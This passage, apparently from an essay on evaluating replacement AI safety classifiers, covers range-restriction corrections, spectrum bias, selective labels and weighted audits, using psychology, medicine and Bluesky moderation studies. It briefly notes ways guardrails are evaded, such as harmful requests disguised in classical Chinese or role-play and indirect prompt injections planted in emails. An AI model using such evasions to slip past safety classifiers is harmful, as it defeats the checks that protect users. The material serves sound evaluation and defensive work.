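Two other critics, Ones and Viswesvaran, pointed out that ability tests show similar correlations with performance in predictive and concurrent studies, and inferred that range restriction is similar in both. Sackett and colleagues reply that part of this evidence comes from the Employment Service's data, where restriction was indirect in both kinds of study because no employer had used the test to hire. They prefer a 1984 meta-analysis by Schmitt and colleagues, in which the average correlation for ability tests was .34 in concurrent studies, .30 in predictive studies where the employer had not used the test to hire, and .26 in predictive studies where it had. The order fits Sackett's argument, but the differences are modest and the three groups of studies may differ in other ways.

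The reply also concedes that restriction is mostly indirect even in predictive studies, because employers combine several tests. It can still be severe, since a test is bound to correlate with a total that includes it. If the tests in a battery correlate an average of .25 with one another, each correlates .79 with the total of two tests and .66 with the total of four.

Sackett and colleagues say that researchers should correct for range restriction when they know either the test's restriction ratio or both how strictly the old method selected and how closely the test correlates with it. *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023), their reply to Oh and colleagues, adds that the studies in a meta-analysis often do not mention how the employees were hired. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what to do without that information. Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics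 functions*, calls any use of corrected validities in selection a dubious practice. Sackett and colleagues disagree, because an employer wants to know how well a test will work on applicants.

Salgado and Moscoso later went back to the Employment Service's technical reports, repeated Hunter's analysis and got a restriction ratio of .77 instead of .67. Sackett and colleagues then adjusted for applicants to a single job varying about 10% less than the workforce, which brings the ratio to .86. The same method gives about .94 for the newer studies. These figures are strong evidence against Hunter's correction, but .86 is still too far from 1 to ignore. Even the simple formula for direct restriction would raise Sackett and colleagues' estimate for the older studies from .32 to .37, and by their own rule that correction now seems warranted.

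Research since then has mostly favoured small corrections. In *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, Steel and Fariborzi (2024) analysed 649 correlations between ability tests and performance from four periods. They found that applicants for the same occupation have become more alike, which they attribute to rising education and to employers who demand degrees. Assuming that applicants vary as much as the general population therefore leads to overcorrection. Steel and Fariborzi conclude that corrections are now minimal in about 75% of cases.

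*Does concurrent validity really estimate predictive validity in psychological testing?* (2025) comes closer to a direct test. It compares employees with applicants, whose scores were not range-restricted, at two large financial institutions. Correcting the employees' results for range restriction would probably have overestimated the validity among applicants, but two companies are a small basis for a general rule. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2024) covers 153 samples from this century and estimates the validity of ability tests at .22. It follows Sackett's rule by correcting only the predictive studies for range restriction, so its estimate cannot count as evidence for that rule.

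However, *Who r u?* (Roth, Le and colleagues, 2017) reports simulations in which corrections that used employees' scores in place of applicants' came out too low, while corrections based on real applicants were accurate. Using a substitute for the applicants' spread can therefore make a correction too high or too low. *Range Restriction Corrections in Personnel Selection* (Le, Oh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a mixed approach meant to overcome a key limitation in applying Case V.

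On balance, Sackett and colleagues are right that researchers should not apply a large correction taken from studies with a different kind of selection. But their critics correctly point out that making no correction amounts to estimating that there was no range restriction, which is sometimes clearly wrong.

### What an AI developer can measure

A company that replaces a safety filter usually has the information that these researchers lacked. The old filter scored every prompt, so if the company kept the scores, it can calculate u_z exactly. It can also run the new classifier on a random sample of all incoming prompts and correlate the two sets of scores. This requires no harm labels and gives R_zx, which the psychologists have mostly had to argue about. The sample has to include blocked prompts, because range restriction also lowers the correlation between the two classifiers. In the example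 above, the correlation would fall from .80 to .71 if the sample included only prompts that passed.

The correlation between the old and new classifiers is likely to be high. The reassurance from Sackett and colleagues applies to old and new methods that differ in kind, such as an interview and an ability test. They name one exception, a new version of the old test, such as a computerised ability test that replaces a paper one, and they consider such studies uncommon in the older literature. For safety classifiers, this exception may well be the normal case, because the old and new classifiers look for the same harms, often under the same written policy, and may share training examples. This is an inference from how companies build classifiers, and a replacement with a very different design could correlate much less with the old classifier.

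The advice to leave a figure uncorrected and call it conservative also works poorly for comparing classifiers. It works when a researcher wants a safe estimate for one test, but a company comparing two classifiers needs to rank them correctly. The figures .51 and .58 are both safe underestimates of .60, but comparing them makes one classifier look better when the two are equal.

If the filter's scores are available and the relationships are roughly linear, the company can reverse the three-variable formula. This is another of the three corrections that Thorndike set out:

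R_xy = (r_xy + m·r_zx·r_zy) / √[(1 + m·r_zx²)(1 + m·r_zy²)], where m = 1/u_z² − 1

All the correlations on the right come from the prompts that passed. In the example, m is .715, and the formula returns .60 for both classifiers.

With rare harms, the relationships are not linear, and the ranking problem can be much worse than the formula suggests. For a filter that blocks the top 1%, the formula lowers the two correlations of .60 only to .59 and just under .60. In the invented traffic from the discussion of direct restriction, the filter's top 1% contains about 740 of the 1,000 harmful prompts. Suppose that both new classifiers are as good as the filter, so that each would also catch about 740 if it flagged 1% of all traffic. The first correlates .80 with the filter and the second .30, both among harmful prompts and among harmless ones. Of the roughly 260 harmful prompts that the filter missed,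 the first classifier catches about 32% and the second about 61%.

Neither the three-variable correction nor Pearson's can repair this. Here the correlation with the filter is useful mainly as a warning. If one candidate correlates much more strongly with the filter than another, the company should have reviewers label some of the blocked prompts too, rather than compare the candidates on screened traffic alone. The filter's score also reflects only the filter's own selection. If suspended accounts or users who gave up have changed the traffic as well, Z is no longer the whole basis for selection, and the company is again like the researcher who does not know how the employees were hired.

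## When harmful cases become rarer and harder

Developers of safety classifiers usually report recall, precision or AUC instead of correlations, and a filter affects each measure differently. When the old filter blocks most harmful prompts, their prevalence in the remaining traffic falls. The harmful prompts that get through are probably also harder to recognise, and the new classifier's scores may cover a narrower range. A company that gets a disappointing result on screened traffic needs to know which of these changes caused it, because a simple recalculation can adjust for lower prevalence but not for harder cases.

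Doctors face the same problem when they develop a test in a hospital and then use it in general practice, where fewer patients are ill and the illness is often milder. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, trace the idea to a 1978 article by Ransohoff and Feinstein, who observed that a study can misrepresent a test if it covers too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. This is usually called spectrum bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes how local referral practices can remove some patients before a study begins and so narrow the range of cases, much as a safety filter does.

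### Which measures change

The table defines five common measures and gives the effect of each change when the other two are absent.

| Measure | Definition | Harmful prompts rarer | Harmful prompts harder | Highest scores missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags | Same | Falls | Falls |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless prompts that it flags | Same | Same | Falls |
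| Precision | Share of flagged prompts that are harmful | Falls | Falls | Usually falls |
| AUC | Chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one | Same | Falls | Usually falls |
| Phi coefficient | Correlation between a yes-or-no verdict and a yes-or-no label | Falls | Falls | Usually falls |

Phi is the validity coefficient for a classifier that returns only a verdict. Let s be recall, f the false-positive rate, p the prevalence and q the share of all prompts that the classifier flags. Then

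phi = (s − f) × √[p(1 − p)] / √[q(1 − q)]

The two square roots are the standard deviations of the labels and of the verdicts. As harmful prompts become rare, the labels lose nearly all their spread. The verdicts keep some, because the classifier goes on flagging harmless prompts by mistake. Phi therefore falls even if recall and the false-positive rate stay exactly the same. (If harmful prompts start out as a large majority, making them rarer can raise phi.)

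### An example with 100,000 prompts

Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 prompts are harmful. The existing filter catches 900 of them and also blocks 990 harmless prompts, which leaves 100 harmful prompts among the 98,110 that get through. Over all the traffic, the new classifier performs exactly as well as the filter, flagging 90% of the harmful prompts and 1% of the harmless ones.

How it does on the remainder depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. If their errors are independent, the new classifier catches 90 of the 100 harmful prompts that the filter missed. If they share blind spots, it might catch only 60. (It would then have to catch 840 of the other 900 to reach 90% overall.)

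| | All traffic | Remainder, independent errors | Remainder, shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts flagged | 900 of 1,000 | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 990 of 99,000 | 980 of 98,010 | 980 of 98,010 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Precision | 48% | 8% | 6% |
| Phi | .65 | .27 | .18 |

With independent errors, the classifier works as well on the remainder as on all the traffic, with the same recall and false-positive rate. Precision drops from 48% to 8% because the remainder has a tenth as many harmful prompts but almost as many harmless ones. A reviewer of the flagged prompts would see about eleven false alarms for every real case, instead of about one. Phi drops from .65 to .27 for the same reason.

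Pearson's correction recovers little of this loss. The verdicts on the remaining cases have 76% of their original spread, and with that restriction ratio the formula raises the correlation only from .27 to .35. The formula assumes that the labels lose only as much spread as the narrower range of verdicts would explain, but here the labels' standard deviation falls by two-thirds.

A company that knows the original prevalence can improve its estimates by recalculating phi with the recall and false-positive rate from the remainder and p set back to 1%. With independent errors, this gives the correct value of .65. With shared blind spots, it raises the estimate of phi from .18 to .47 and that of precision from 6% to 38%. Adjusting for prevalence cannot remove the rest of the shortfall, which comes from the harder mix of cases.

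Shared mistakes about harmless prompts have the opposite effect. Suppose the filter has already blocked half of the 990 harmless prompts that the new classifier would flag. The classifier's false-positive rate on the remaining harmless prompts is then 0.5%. Even with recall at 60%, precision rises from 6% to 11% and phi from .18 to .25. A new classifier that closely resembles the old filter can therefore look better at leaving harmless prompts alone than it is.

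The same arithmetic applies when cancer researchers try a second scan on women whose first scan was clear. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* (Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues, 2010) models such a trial, with values chosen to resemble mammography followed by magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Of every 100 cancers in the model, MRI finds 86, mammography misses 31, and both scans miss 9. MRI therefore finds 22 of the 31 cancers that mammography missed, or 71%. If the two scans' errors were independent, both would miss only about 4 of every 100 cancers.

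However, a cancer that both scans miss usually stays undiagnosed during the trial. If only one in ten is found, as in the model, the researchers would see a figure of 96% instead of 71%. A company would make the same error if its reviewers labelled only the prompts that at least one of its two classifiers had flagged.

### AUC without the highest scores

AUC does not depend on prevalence, because it compares one random harmful prompt with one random harmless prompt, however many there are of each. It does depend on the range of scores. Suppose a classifier sorts prompts into three bands:

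| Score band | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 70% |
| Middle | 20% | 20% |
| High | 70% | 10% |

A harmful prompt in the high band scores above 90% of the harmless prompts and ties with the other 10%. If a tie counts as half a win, it wins 95% of its comparisons. A harmful prompt in the middle band wins 80%, and one in the low band wins 35%. The AUC is the average over all harmful prompts:

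(.70 × .95) + (.20 × .80) + (.10 × .35) = .86

Suppose a filter has removed the high band. A third of the remaining harmful prompts are in the low band and two-thirds are in the middle, while 78% of the harmless ones are in the low band and 22% are in the middle. The same calculation gives .72. Each remaining prompt gets the same score as before, but the filter has removed the harmful prompts that the classifier separated best from the harmless ones.

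So an AUC computed on screened traffic avoids the prevalence problem in the previous example, but range restriction still affects it. The company cannot correct for range restriction by adding harmless prompts or reweighting the two groups, because neither step restores the missing harmful prompts.

### The same classifier on four samples of posts

Usher-Smith and colleagues explain why the mix of cases affects a test's error rates. Many diseases are a matter of degree, every test has some error, and the people a test misclassifies tend to be close to the cut-off. When they simulated a population that becomes healthier overall, sensitivity (the medical term for recall) fell because more of the remaining patients were borderline. Specificity, the share of healthy people the test clears, rose. They also cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which about a third showed a statistically significant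 link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity.

Data from the social network Bluesky show a similar pattern. Bluesky publishes its posts along with the labels its moderation system attaches to them, so outsiders can see what the system flagged and what it missed. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Majumdar, Paul and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 posts and judged every post themselves under Bluesky's policy. They then had several AI models judge the same posts. The table gives the results for Google's Gemini 3.5 when it had the full policy. The false-positive rates for the last three samples and the phi values are approximate because they were calculated from rounded published figures for precision, recall and the share of harmful posts.

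| Sample | Harmful | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts by verified organisations | 0% | – | 0% | – | – | – |
| Random posts | 2.7% | 67% | 1.5% | 55% | .60 | .60 |
| Unflagged posts that most resemble flagged ones | 34.6% | 87% | 12% | 80% | .83 | .74 |
| Posts that Bluesky had flagged | 83.7% | 97% | 68% | 88% | .92 | .40 |

Where harm is rarer, recall is lower and the model clears more of the harmless posts, as the medical simulation would predict. The false-positive rate varies most. Gemini flags none of the posts by organisations such as news outlets and universities, but about two-thirds of the harmless posts that Bluesky had flagged. Those posts presumably look harmful, and people might reasonably disagree about some of them. The overlap is also evidence that two quite different systems can raise the same false alarms.

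Precision and F1 are highest on the flagged posts, even though the false-positive rate is also highest there. Since 84% of those posts are harmful, a rule that flagged all of them would have an F1 of .91, almost the same as Gemini's .92. Phi, which does not reward flagging everything, is lowest on those posts. Correcting only for prevalence would badly underestimate precision on random posts. Gemini's 97% recall and 68% false-positive rate on the flagged posts would imply a precision of about 4% on random posts, but its actual precision there was 55%.

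A platform that compares models only on flagged posts can also miss large differences between them. Majumdar and colleagues compared Shieldstral, a safety model, with the general-purpose Mistral model it was built on. Both had an F1 of .91 on the flagged posts. On random posts, Shieldstral scored .13 and Mistral .35, because Shieldstral flagged 34% of them.

The samples give limited evidence about the harmful posts that existing moderation misses. Majumdar and colleagues picked the unflagged posts in the table that were most similar to flagged posts, so the harmful ones among them resemble what Bluesky already catches. A random sample of unflagged posts would probably give a lower recall than 87%. The random sample contained only about 27 harmful posts, so although the measured recall was 67%, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 80%.

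Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, audited Bluesky's own system in a similar way. They agreed with 83.7% of its decisions on 1,000 flagged posts, but found that it had flagged only 22.2% of the harmful posts in a random sample of 1,000. The flagged posts alone could not have revealed this low recall, because a system's recall is by construction 100% on posts it has flagged and 0% on posts it has not.

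A filter this weak barely distorts the validation of its replacement. Removing everything that Bluesky flagged would lower the prevalence among random posts from 2.7% to about 2.1%, whereas the filter in the 100,000-prompt example lowers prevalence from 1% to 0.1%. As the existing filter improves, the traffic it lets through becomes less like the traffic its replacement will have to classify.

### Benchmarks of obvious cases

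The Bluesky samples also suggest how much range enhancement can inflate a classifier's measured performance when a benchmark leaves out the unclear cases. On a benchmark combining the roughly 837 harmful posts among the flagged ones with the 1,000 posts by verified organisations, Gemini would have a recall of 97%, no false positives and a phi of about .97, compared with a phi of .60 on random posts.

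Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrate the mistake with an invented medical example. A study of a test for bacterial infection compares 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic. Sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. A family doctor knows that 10% of patients with such symptoms have a bacterial infection, and calculates that a positive result means a 78% chance of infection. But when researchers test a sample of the general population, sensitivity is 72% and specificity is 92%, so a positive result means only a 50% chance of infection. The doctor used the right prevalence but took the error rates from a study of patients who were too easy to tell apart.

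Public sets of harmful prompts often have this weakness. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, report that commonly used sets contain only about 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that popular ones such as AdvBench and XSTest consist mainly of short, repetitive and straightforward requests. They want more realistic prompts, but they also recommend limiting harmful content to what most or all developers would consider harmful and making the harmless prompts unambiguous. This makes comparisons between developers fairer but leaves out the borderline requests on which their policies differ.

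How much this inflates a result depends on what the curators discard. In the three-band example, dropping the middle band raises the AUC only from .86 to .875, because the classifier's worst mistakes are still in the sample. If the curators also discard harmful prompts that look innocent and harmless prompts that look alarming, most of those mistakes disappear and the AUC approaches 1.

Some curators include cases of intermediate severity. For *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026), trained annotators wrote prompts at four levels of severity, from safe to high. According to the paper, its results are unsuitable for estimating prevalence in production because the share of harmful prompts is deliberately high.

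Many benchmarks contain a far higher share of harmful cases than real traffic, which inflates precision even when the cases are no easier. According to *NaijaHate* (2024), hate speech makes up 31% of the usual English evaluation sets but 0.16% of a representative sample of Nigerian tweets. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have 98% precision at the English sets' rate of hate speech and 13% at the Nigerian sample's rate. The best average precision (precision averaged over the possible cut-offs) on real-world data in the study was 34%, and *NaijaHate* suggests that the rarity of hate speech may explain the low score.

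*HateDay* (2024) also found that academic test sets greatly overestimate how well classifiers perform on random tweets, and points to the mix of cases as well as the rarity of hate speech as reasons. Real traffic contains much more offensive but non-hateful material, which classifiers confuse with hate speech. The groups that hateful tweets attack also differ from those that academic datasets focus on.

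Apart from range enhancement, benchmark results can also be inflated when classifiers learn to recognise whole collections of prompts. In Fomin's study, a separate model could identify a prompt's collection 96.6% of the time. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from familiar datasets, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets. The paper concludes that the probes had learned superficial patterns. These failures come from what the probes learned in training, so the range of scores in the test set is not the main explanation.

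### When policy, language or length explains the gap

A classifier can also do badly on production traffic because its definition of harm differs from the one used to label the traffic. In the Bluesky study, Llama Guard 4, a safety model from Meta, had 9% precision and 42% recall on random posts when it applied its own policy. When Majumdar and colleagues gave it Bluesky's policy, precision rose to 16% and recall to 50%, and the share of posts by verified organisations that it flagged fell from 15% to 4%. Range restriction cannot explain the improvement, because the posts were the same both times. But the difference in policy explains only part of Llama Guard's poor performance, because the general-purpose model it was built on reached 30% precision and 83% recall with the same instructions.

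*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares how guardrails (safety classifiers) perform on public benchmarks and on threats from live traffic. Researchers at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, selected six threats that the company's deployed guardrail had missed. They built a test set for each from production traffic, adding some harmless cases where real ones were scarce. Three of the sets contain disguised harmful requests, such as requests rewritten in classical Chinese. The other three cover topics that the guardrail had not been trained on. The table gives average F1 scores for Sangfor's original guardrail and three others.

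| Guardrail | Six public benchmarks | Six threats from live traffic | Live threats without territorial claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sangfor's original | .85 | .58 | .66 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | .86 | .66 | .75 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | .88 | .73 | .85 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | .73 | .46 | .55 |

Every guardrail does much worse on the live threats. Sangfor's own does worse partly because the researchers were looking for its failures when they chose the threats. They did not use the other guardrails to choose them, but those guardrails may share some of its weaknesses.

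Much of the difference comes from one of the six sets, which consists of false claims about which country a territory belongs to, often inside an otherwise trivial question. Sangfor's categories follow the content rules of the country where its customers operate, and they include violations of territorial sovereignty under national security. Other developers probably have no such category. Without this set, the gap for YuFeng-XGuard shrinks from .16 to .03, so most of its apparent failure on live traffic looks like a difference in policy. Ming and colleagues attribute part of LlamaGuard's gap to language, since it relies mainly on English templates and handles mixed Chinese and English traffic poorly.

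F1 also obscures a high false-positive rate in these data. Sangfor's original guardrail had a respectable-looking F1 of .84 on prompts that hide a harmful request in role-play. It caught 97% of the harmful prompts but also flagged 67% of the harmless ones, which is too many for a live product.

Guardrails do not always score well on public benchmarks. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) ran three guardrails on 13 public datasets. Average accuracy was between 58% and 69%, and the guardrails missed 46% to 59% of the items they should have flagged. Qwen3Guard-8B, which averaged .86 on the benchmarks in the Sangfor study, missed 46% of such items here. Four of the 13 datasets consist of indirect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in material an AI assistant will read, such as an email. The most likely reason for the difference is again policy,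 since a model trained to recognise harmful requests may not flag an email that asks for a file.

Faulkner and colleagues at Microsoft explain why companies so often rely on these benchmarks. Contracts and privacy rules can forbid people, and sometimes other models, from inspecting customers' prompts. The company then knows what its guardrail decided but not whether the decision was right.

Longer prompts can also make harmful requests harder to detect. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes developed at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Existing probe designs trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. A probe that averages its score over a whole prompt can miss a few harmful lines in a long document because the surrounding harmless text dilutes the signal. Designs that respond to the highest-scoring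 part of the text did better on long prompts.

They found the problem because they measured errors separately for different kinds of prompt. They measured four false-positive rates, including one for long prompts from random traffic and two for harmless prompts that resemble attacks. They also measured five miss rates, which cover short, long and multi-turn attacks, known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) and attacks generated by an automated system. A single accuracy figure would have combined these rates in the test set's proportions. With separate rates, a company can calculate precision for its own mix of traffic. If performance drops after launch, it can also check whether a particular kind of prompt has become harder to classify or just more common.

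## Outcomes that a filter prevents anyone from seeing

A company needs labels to measure error rates for each kind of prompt, and its existing filter affects which labels it can get. Reviewers can label a blocked prompt if the company kept it, but many safety classifiers also score responses, and a blocked prompt has none. Reviewers cannot tell from the prompt alone whether the assistant would have refused, given harmless generalities or supplied working instructions.

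Computer scientists use the term selective labels for outcomes that people can observe only for the cases an earlier decision let through. The term comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), which uses bail as its example. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases him.

Medical statisticians study a closely related problem called verification bias, for which Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. Doctors order a definitive test, such as a biopsy, mainly for patients whose screening result was abnormal. According to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a study that counts only the patients with a definitive result usually overestimates the screening test's sensitivity and underestimates its specificity. Screened chat traffic is selected in the opposite way, because the company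 labels the prompts that the filter passed. Recall therefore tends to be underestimated, as it was for the classifier that shared the filter's blind spots.

Cronin and Vickers (2008) illustrate the correction in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* with an invented example in which 500 patients have a scan. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. The Begg and Greenes correction applies the cancer rate in each biopsied group to everyone with the same scan result. That gives about 67 cancers among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones, which lowers the scan's estimated detection rate to 57%.

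The correction assumes that selection does not depend on the outcome, given what the researchers recorded. Here, among patients with the same scan result, those who had a biopsy must be no more likely to have cancer than those who did not. The assumption fails if doctors also ordered biopsies because of unrecorded symptoms. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) point out in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that researchers cannot test this assumption with the study's own data, because the test would require the unrecorded information.

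### Auditing both sides of the filter

An AI company can make the assumption true by choosing at random which prompts to review. It has to score every prompt before the filter acts, and keep the text and both classifiers' scores. Reviewers then label random samples of the blocked and the allowed prompts, because scores alone do not show which verdicts are right.

This example uses the same 100,000 prompts as the discussion of prevalence, in the version where the new classifier shares the filter's blind spots. The company reviews 10% of the blocked prompts and 50% of the allowed ones.

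| | All prompts | Reviewed | Harmful among those reviewed | Caught by the new classifier | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 1,890 | 189 | 90 | 84 | 10 |
| Allowed | 98,110 | 49,055 | 50 | 30 | 2 |

Simply pooling the reviews gives a recall of 114 out of 140, or 81%. This is too low because the audit covers half of the allowed prompts, where the classifier does badly, but only a tenth of the blocked ones. Inverse-probability weighting corrects the imbalance by counting each reviewed prompt as 1/q prompts, where q was its chance of being reviewed:

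recall = (84 × 10 + 30 × 2) / (90 × 10 + 50 × 2) = 900 / 1,000 = 90%

With samples of this size, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 85% to 95%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the blocked prompts, because the six harmful ones that the classifier missed represent 60.

The allowed traffic poses a different problem, because harmful prompts are rare in it. Reviewers have to read 49,055 allowed prompts to find 50 harmful ones, whereas 189 blocked prompts yield 90. At a minute per prompt, the allowed prompts take about 800 hours to review and the blocked ones about three. A company would be tempted to review only 1% of the allowed traffic, or 981 prompts, which on average contain one harmful prompt with a weight of 100. The existing filter's true recall is 90%, and the table shows how much the estimate from such a small sample depends on chance.

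| Harmful prompts found among the 981 | Chance of this result | Estimated recall of the existing filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 100% |
| 1 | 37% | 90% |
| 2 | 18% | 82% |
| 3 | 6% | 75% |

The new classifier's estimated recall can also depend heavily on a single prompt. When the audit finds only one harmful prompt among the allowed ones, the estimate is 94% if the classifier caught that prompt and 84% if it did not.

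Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in medical screening. In their example, the corrected sensitivity is 77% if the biopsies find two cancers among patients with normal scans, 87% if they find one and 100% if they find none. They also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people with a true AUC of .75, in which 10% had the definitive test. Over 2,000 repetitions, the corrected AUC was right on average, but the middle 95% of values ran from .58 to .86. A study of 100 people who all had the definitive test would be about as precise.

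A company that finds no harmful prompts in a sample of allowed traffic should therefore report an upper limit on how many its filter missed, instead of a recall of 100%. If a random sample of 981 allowed prompts contains no harmful ones, the 95% upper limit on the harmful share is about 3 in 981. That is about 300 harmful prompts in all the allowed traffic, so the filter's recall could be as low as 75%. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) derives guarantees of this kind for any system that discards most of a collection. The guarantees hold only if the developer fixed the system before seeing the audit's labels, so a company that adjusts its threshold after reading the results needs a fresh sample.

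Sampling likely violations at a higher rate reduces the work of an audit. In the example, the new classifier flags 1,040 of the allowed prompts, and reviewers could read them all in a few days. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system for online platforms that combines model-assisted random sampling with labels from a language model and gives daily estimates with confidence intervals. But this kind of sampling helps little with harmful prompts that every model scores as harmless. In the example, the 97,070 prompts that neither classifier flags include 40 harmful ones, or about one in 2,400. Any that reviewers find will carry large weights in the estimate.

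A platform can sometimes show that recall is too low without a random audit. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) uses misses that the platform has already confirmed, for instance by removing a post later. If nearly all removals are correct, a platform with 95% recall has about 5.3 misses for every 100 removals (5/95 = .053), so a higher rate of confirmed misses means that recall is below 95%. The existing filter in the example blocks 900 harmful prompts, so 48 confirmed misses would be enough to show this. A small number of confirmed misses doesn't show that recall is adequate, because users may not have reported the rest. The check can also wrongly indicate low recall if removals fall for another reason, such as a narrower policy.

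### An audited system in production

Pinterest runs a system much like the one in the example, but it looks for low-quality content rather than harm. *PINSIEVE* (Gao, Wu et al., 2026) describes a model that scores the items that simpler models leave uncertain. Items below a threshold pass automatically, and people review the rest. Pinterest also sends a random sample of the passed items to reviewers and records each item's chance of selection. The estimated miss rate is the weighted number of bad items that passed, divided by the weighted number of all bad items.

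Pinterest ran the model in shadow mode for three weeks alongside the module it was to replace, then put it into production. The share of uncertain items that passed without review rose from 20.48% to 41.99%, and the estimated miss rate fell slightly. Without the audit, Pinterest would have had labels mainly for items above the threshold and could not have told whether the higher pass rate let more bad items through.

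Gao and colleagues cap extreme weights so that no single item dominates the estimate, which makes it steadier but slightly biased. They report neither the audit rate nor a margin of error for the miss rate, so it is unclear how many bad items the comparison depends on. The estimate also leaves out any item that the simpler models decided wrongly before it could reach the new model.

### When the chance of observation is zero

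Weighting works only if every kind of case has some chance of getting a label. If reviewers never look at blocked prompts, q is zero for them and 1/q is undefined. The calculation still produces an estimate, because the reviewed prompts all have valid weights, but that estimate describes only the allowed traffic. In the example, the estimate would be 60% instead of 90%.

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, explain that weighting also becomes very imprecise when the chance of observing an outcome is close to zero, and that threshold-based decisions tend to cause this. A safety filter is an extreme case because it blocks everything above its threshold. Recording every factor that mattered to the decision does not help. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) likewise argues that standard adjustments often fail even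 when no relevant factor is hidden.

What remains without further assumptions is a worst-case bound. Suppose the company ran the new classifier on all the traffic and kept its verdicts, but deleted the text of the blocked prompts before anyone could label them. It knows that the new classifier flagged 850 of the 1,890 blocked prompts. Suppose it also knows, from a complete review of the allowed traffic, that the classifier caught 60 of the 100 harmful prompts there. The new classifier looks worst if the 850 were all harmless and the other 1,040 all harmful, and best if it was the other way round:

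lowest recall = 60 / (100 + 1,040) = 5%

highest recall = (60 + 850) / (100 + 850) = 96%

Such a range is useless for choosing a classifier. The bounds on the share of all prompts that the classifier gets wrong are much tighter, at 1.0% and 2.9%, because the blocked prompts make up only 1.9% of the traffic. Those prompts have little effect on the overall error rate, even though they may include nearly all the harm.

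Bounds are more useful for comparing two systems, because only the cases where the systems disagree affect the difference in their error rates. D'Amour (2025), a researcher at Google DeepMind, explains this in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, a commentary on work by Ben-Michael and colleagues. He advised a company that wanted to automate decisions about very small loans. The company could look up whether a borrower repaid if its loan officers had approved a loan that the new system would refuse, but it had no repayment record if they had refused a loan that the system would approve. If wrong approvals and wrong refusals count equally, the gap between the bounds on the difference in error rates is twice the share of cases that the officers refused and the system would approve.

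For the company with the filter, that group is the 1,040 blocked prompts that the new classifier would let through. If the assistant would have answered all of them harmfully, switching classifiers would allow 1,040 more harmful responses per 100,000 prompts. If it would have answered none of them harmfully, the old filter prevented no harm by blocking them.

Lakkaraju and colleagues narrow the uncertainty in another way, by using differences between decision-makers. A lenient judge releases defendants whom a strict one would detain, so researchers can observe outcomes in more of the lenient judge's cases. A company that runs the same filter at different thresholds in different products could do something similar if the users and requests are comparable. It would still have no responses to the prompts that even its loosest threshold blocks.

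### Generating the missing responses

An AI company can often run a blocked prompt through the assistant offline and label the result, whereas a lender cannot find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The company should start with the 1,040 prompts on which the classifiers disagree. It needs the same model version, the earlier conversation, any attached files and the product's hidden instructions to the assistant. It should also generate several answers to each prompt, because answers vary between runs.

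Testing blocked requests on an offline copy works best when a single response determines whether harm occurred. It works less well for long conversations, because nobody knows what the user would have asked next, and a user who gets a partial refusal may rephrase the request several times. For an assistant that uses tools, the company would also have to reconstruct the websites and files the assistant would have found. The test also cannot show whether the user would have acted on the answer.

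This problem is harder in medicine because doctors cannot rerun a treatment decision. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,497 patients treated after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody could know whether they would have recovered, in many cases because doctors had withdrawn life support. Three to five experts estimated each of these patients' chances of recovery if treatment had continued.

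Shen and colleagues measure a prediction model's accuracy on the patients with known outcomes and, separately, its agreement with the experts' estimates for the other patients. Models with similar AUCs on the known outcomes gave noticeably different probabilities for the other patients. A company that generates missing responses should probably also calculate recall separately for real and generated responses. Generated responses are better evidence than an expert's guess about a patient, but they still depend on how well the company rebuilt the conversation.

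### When nobody recorded the reasons for selection

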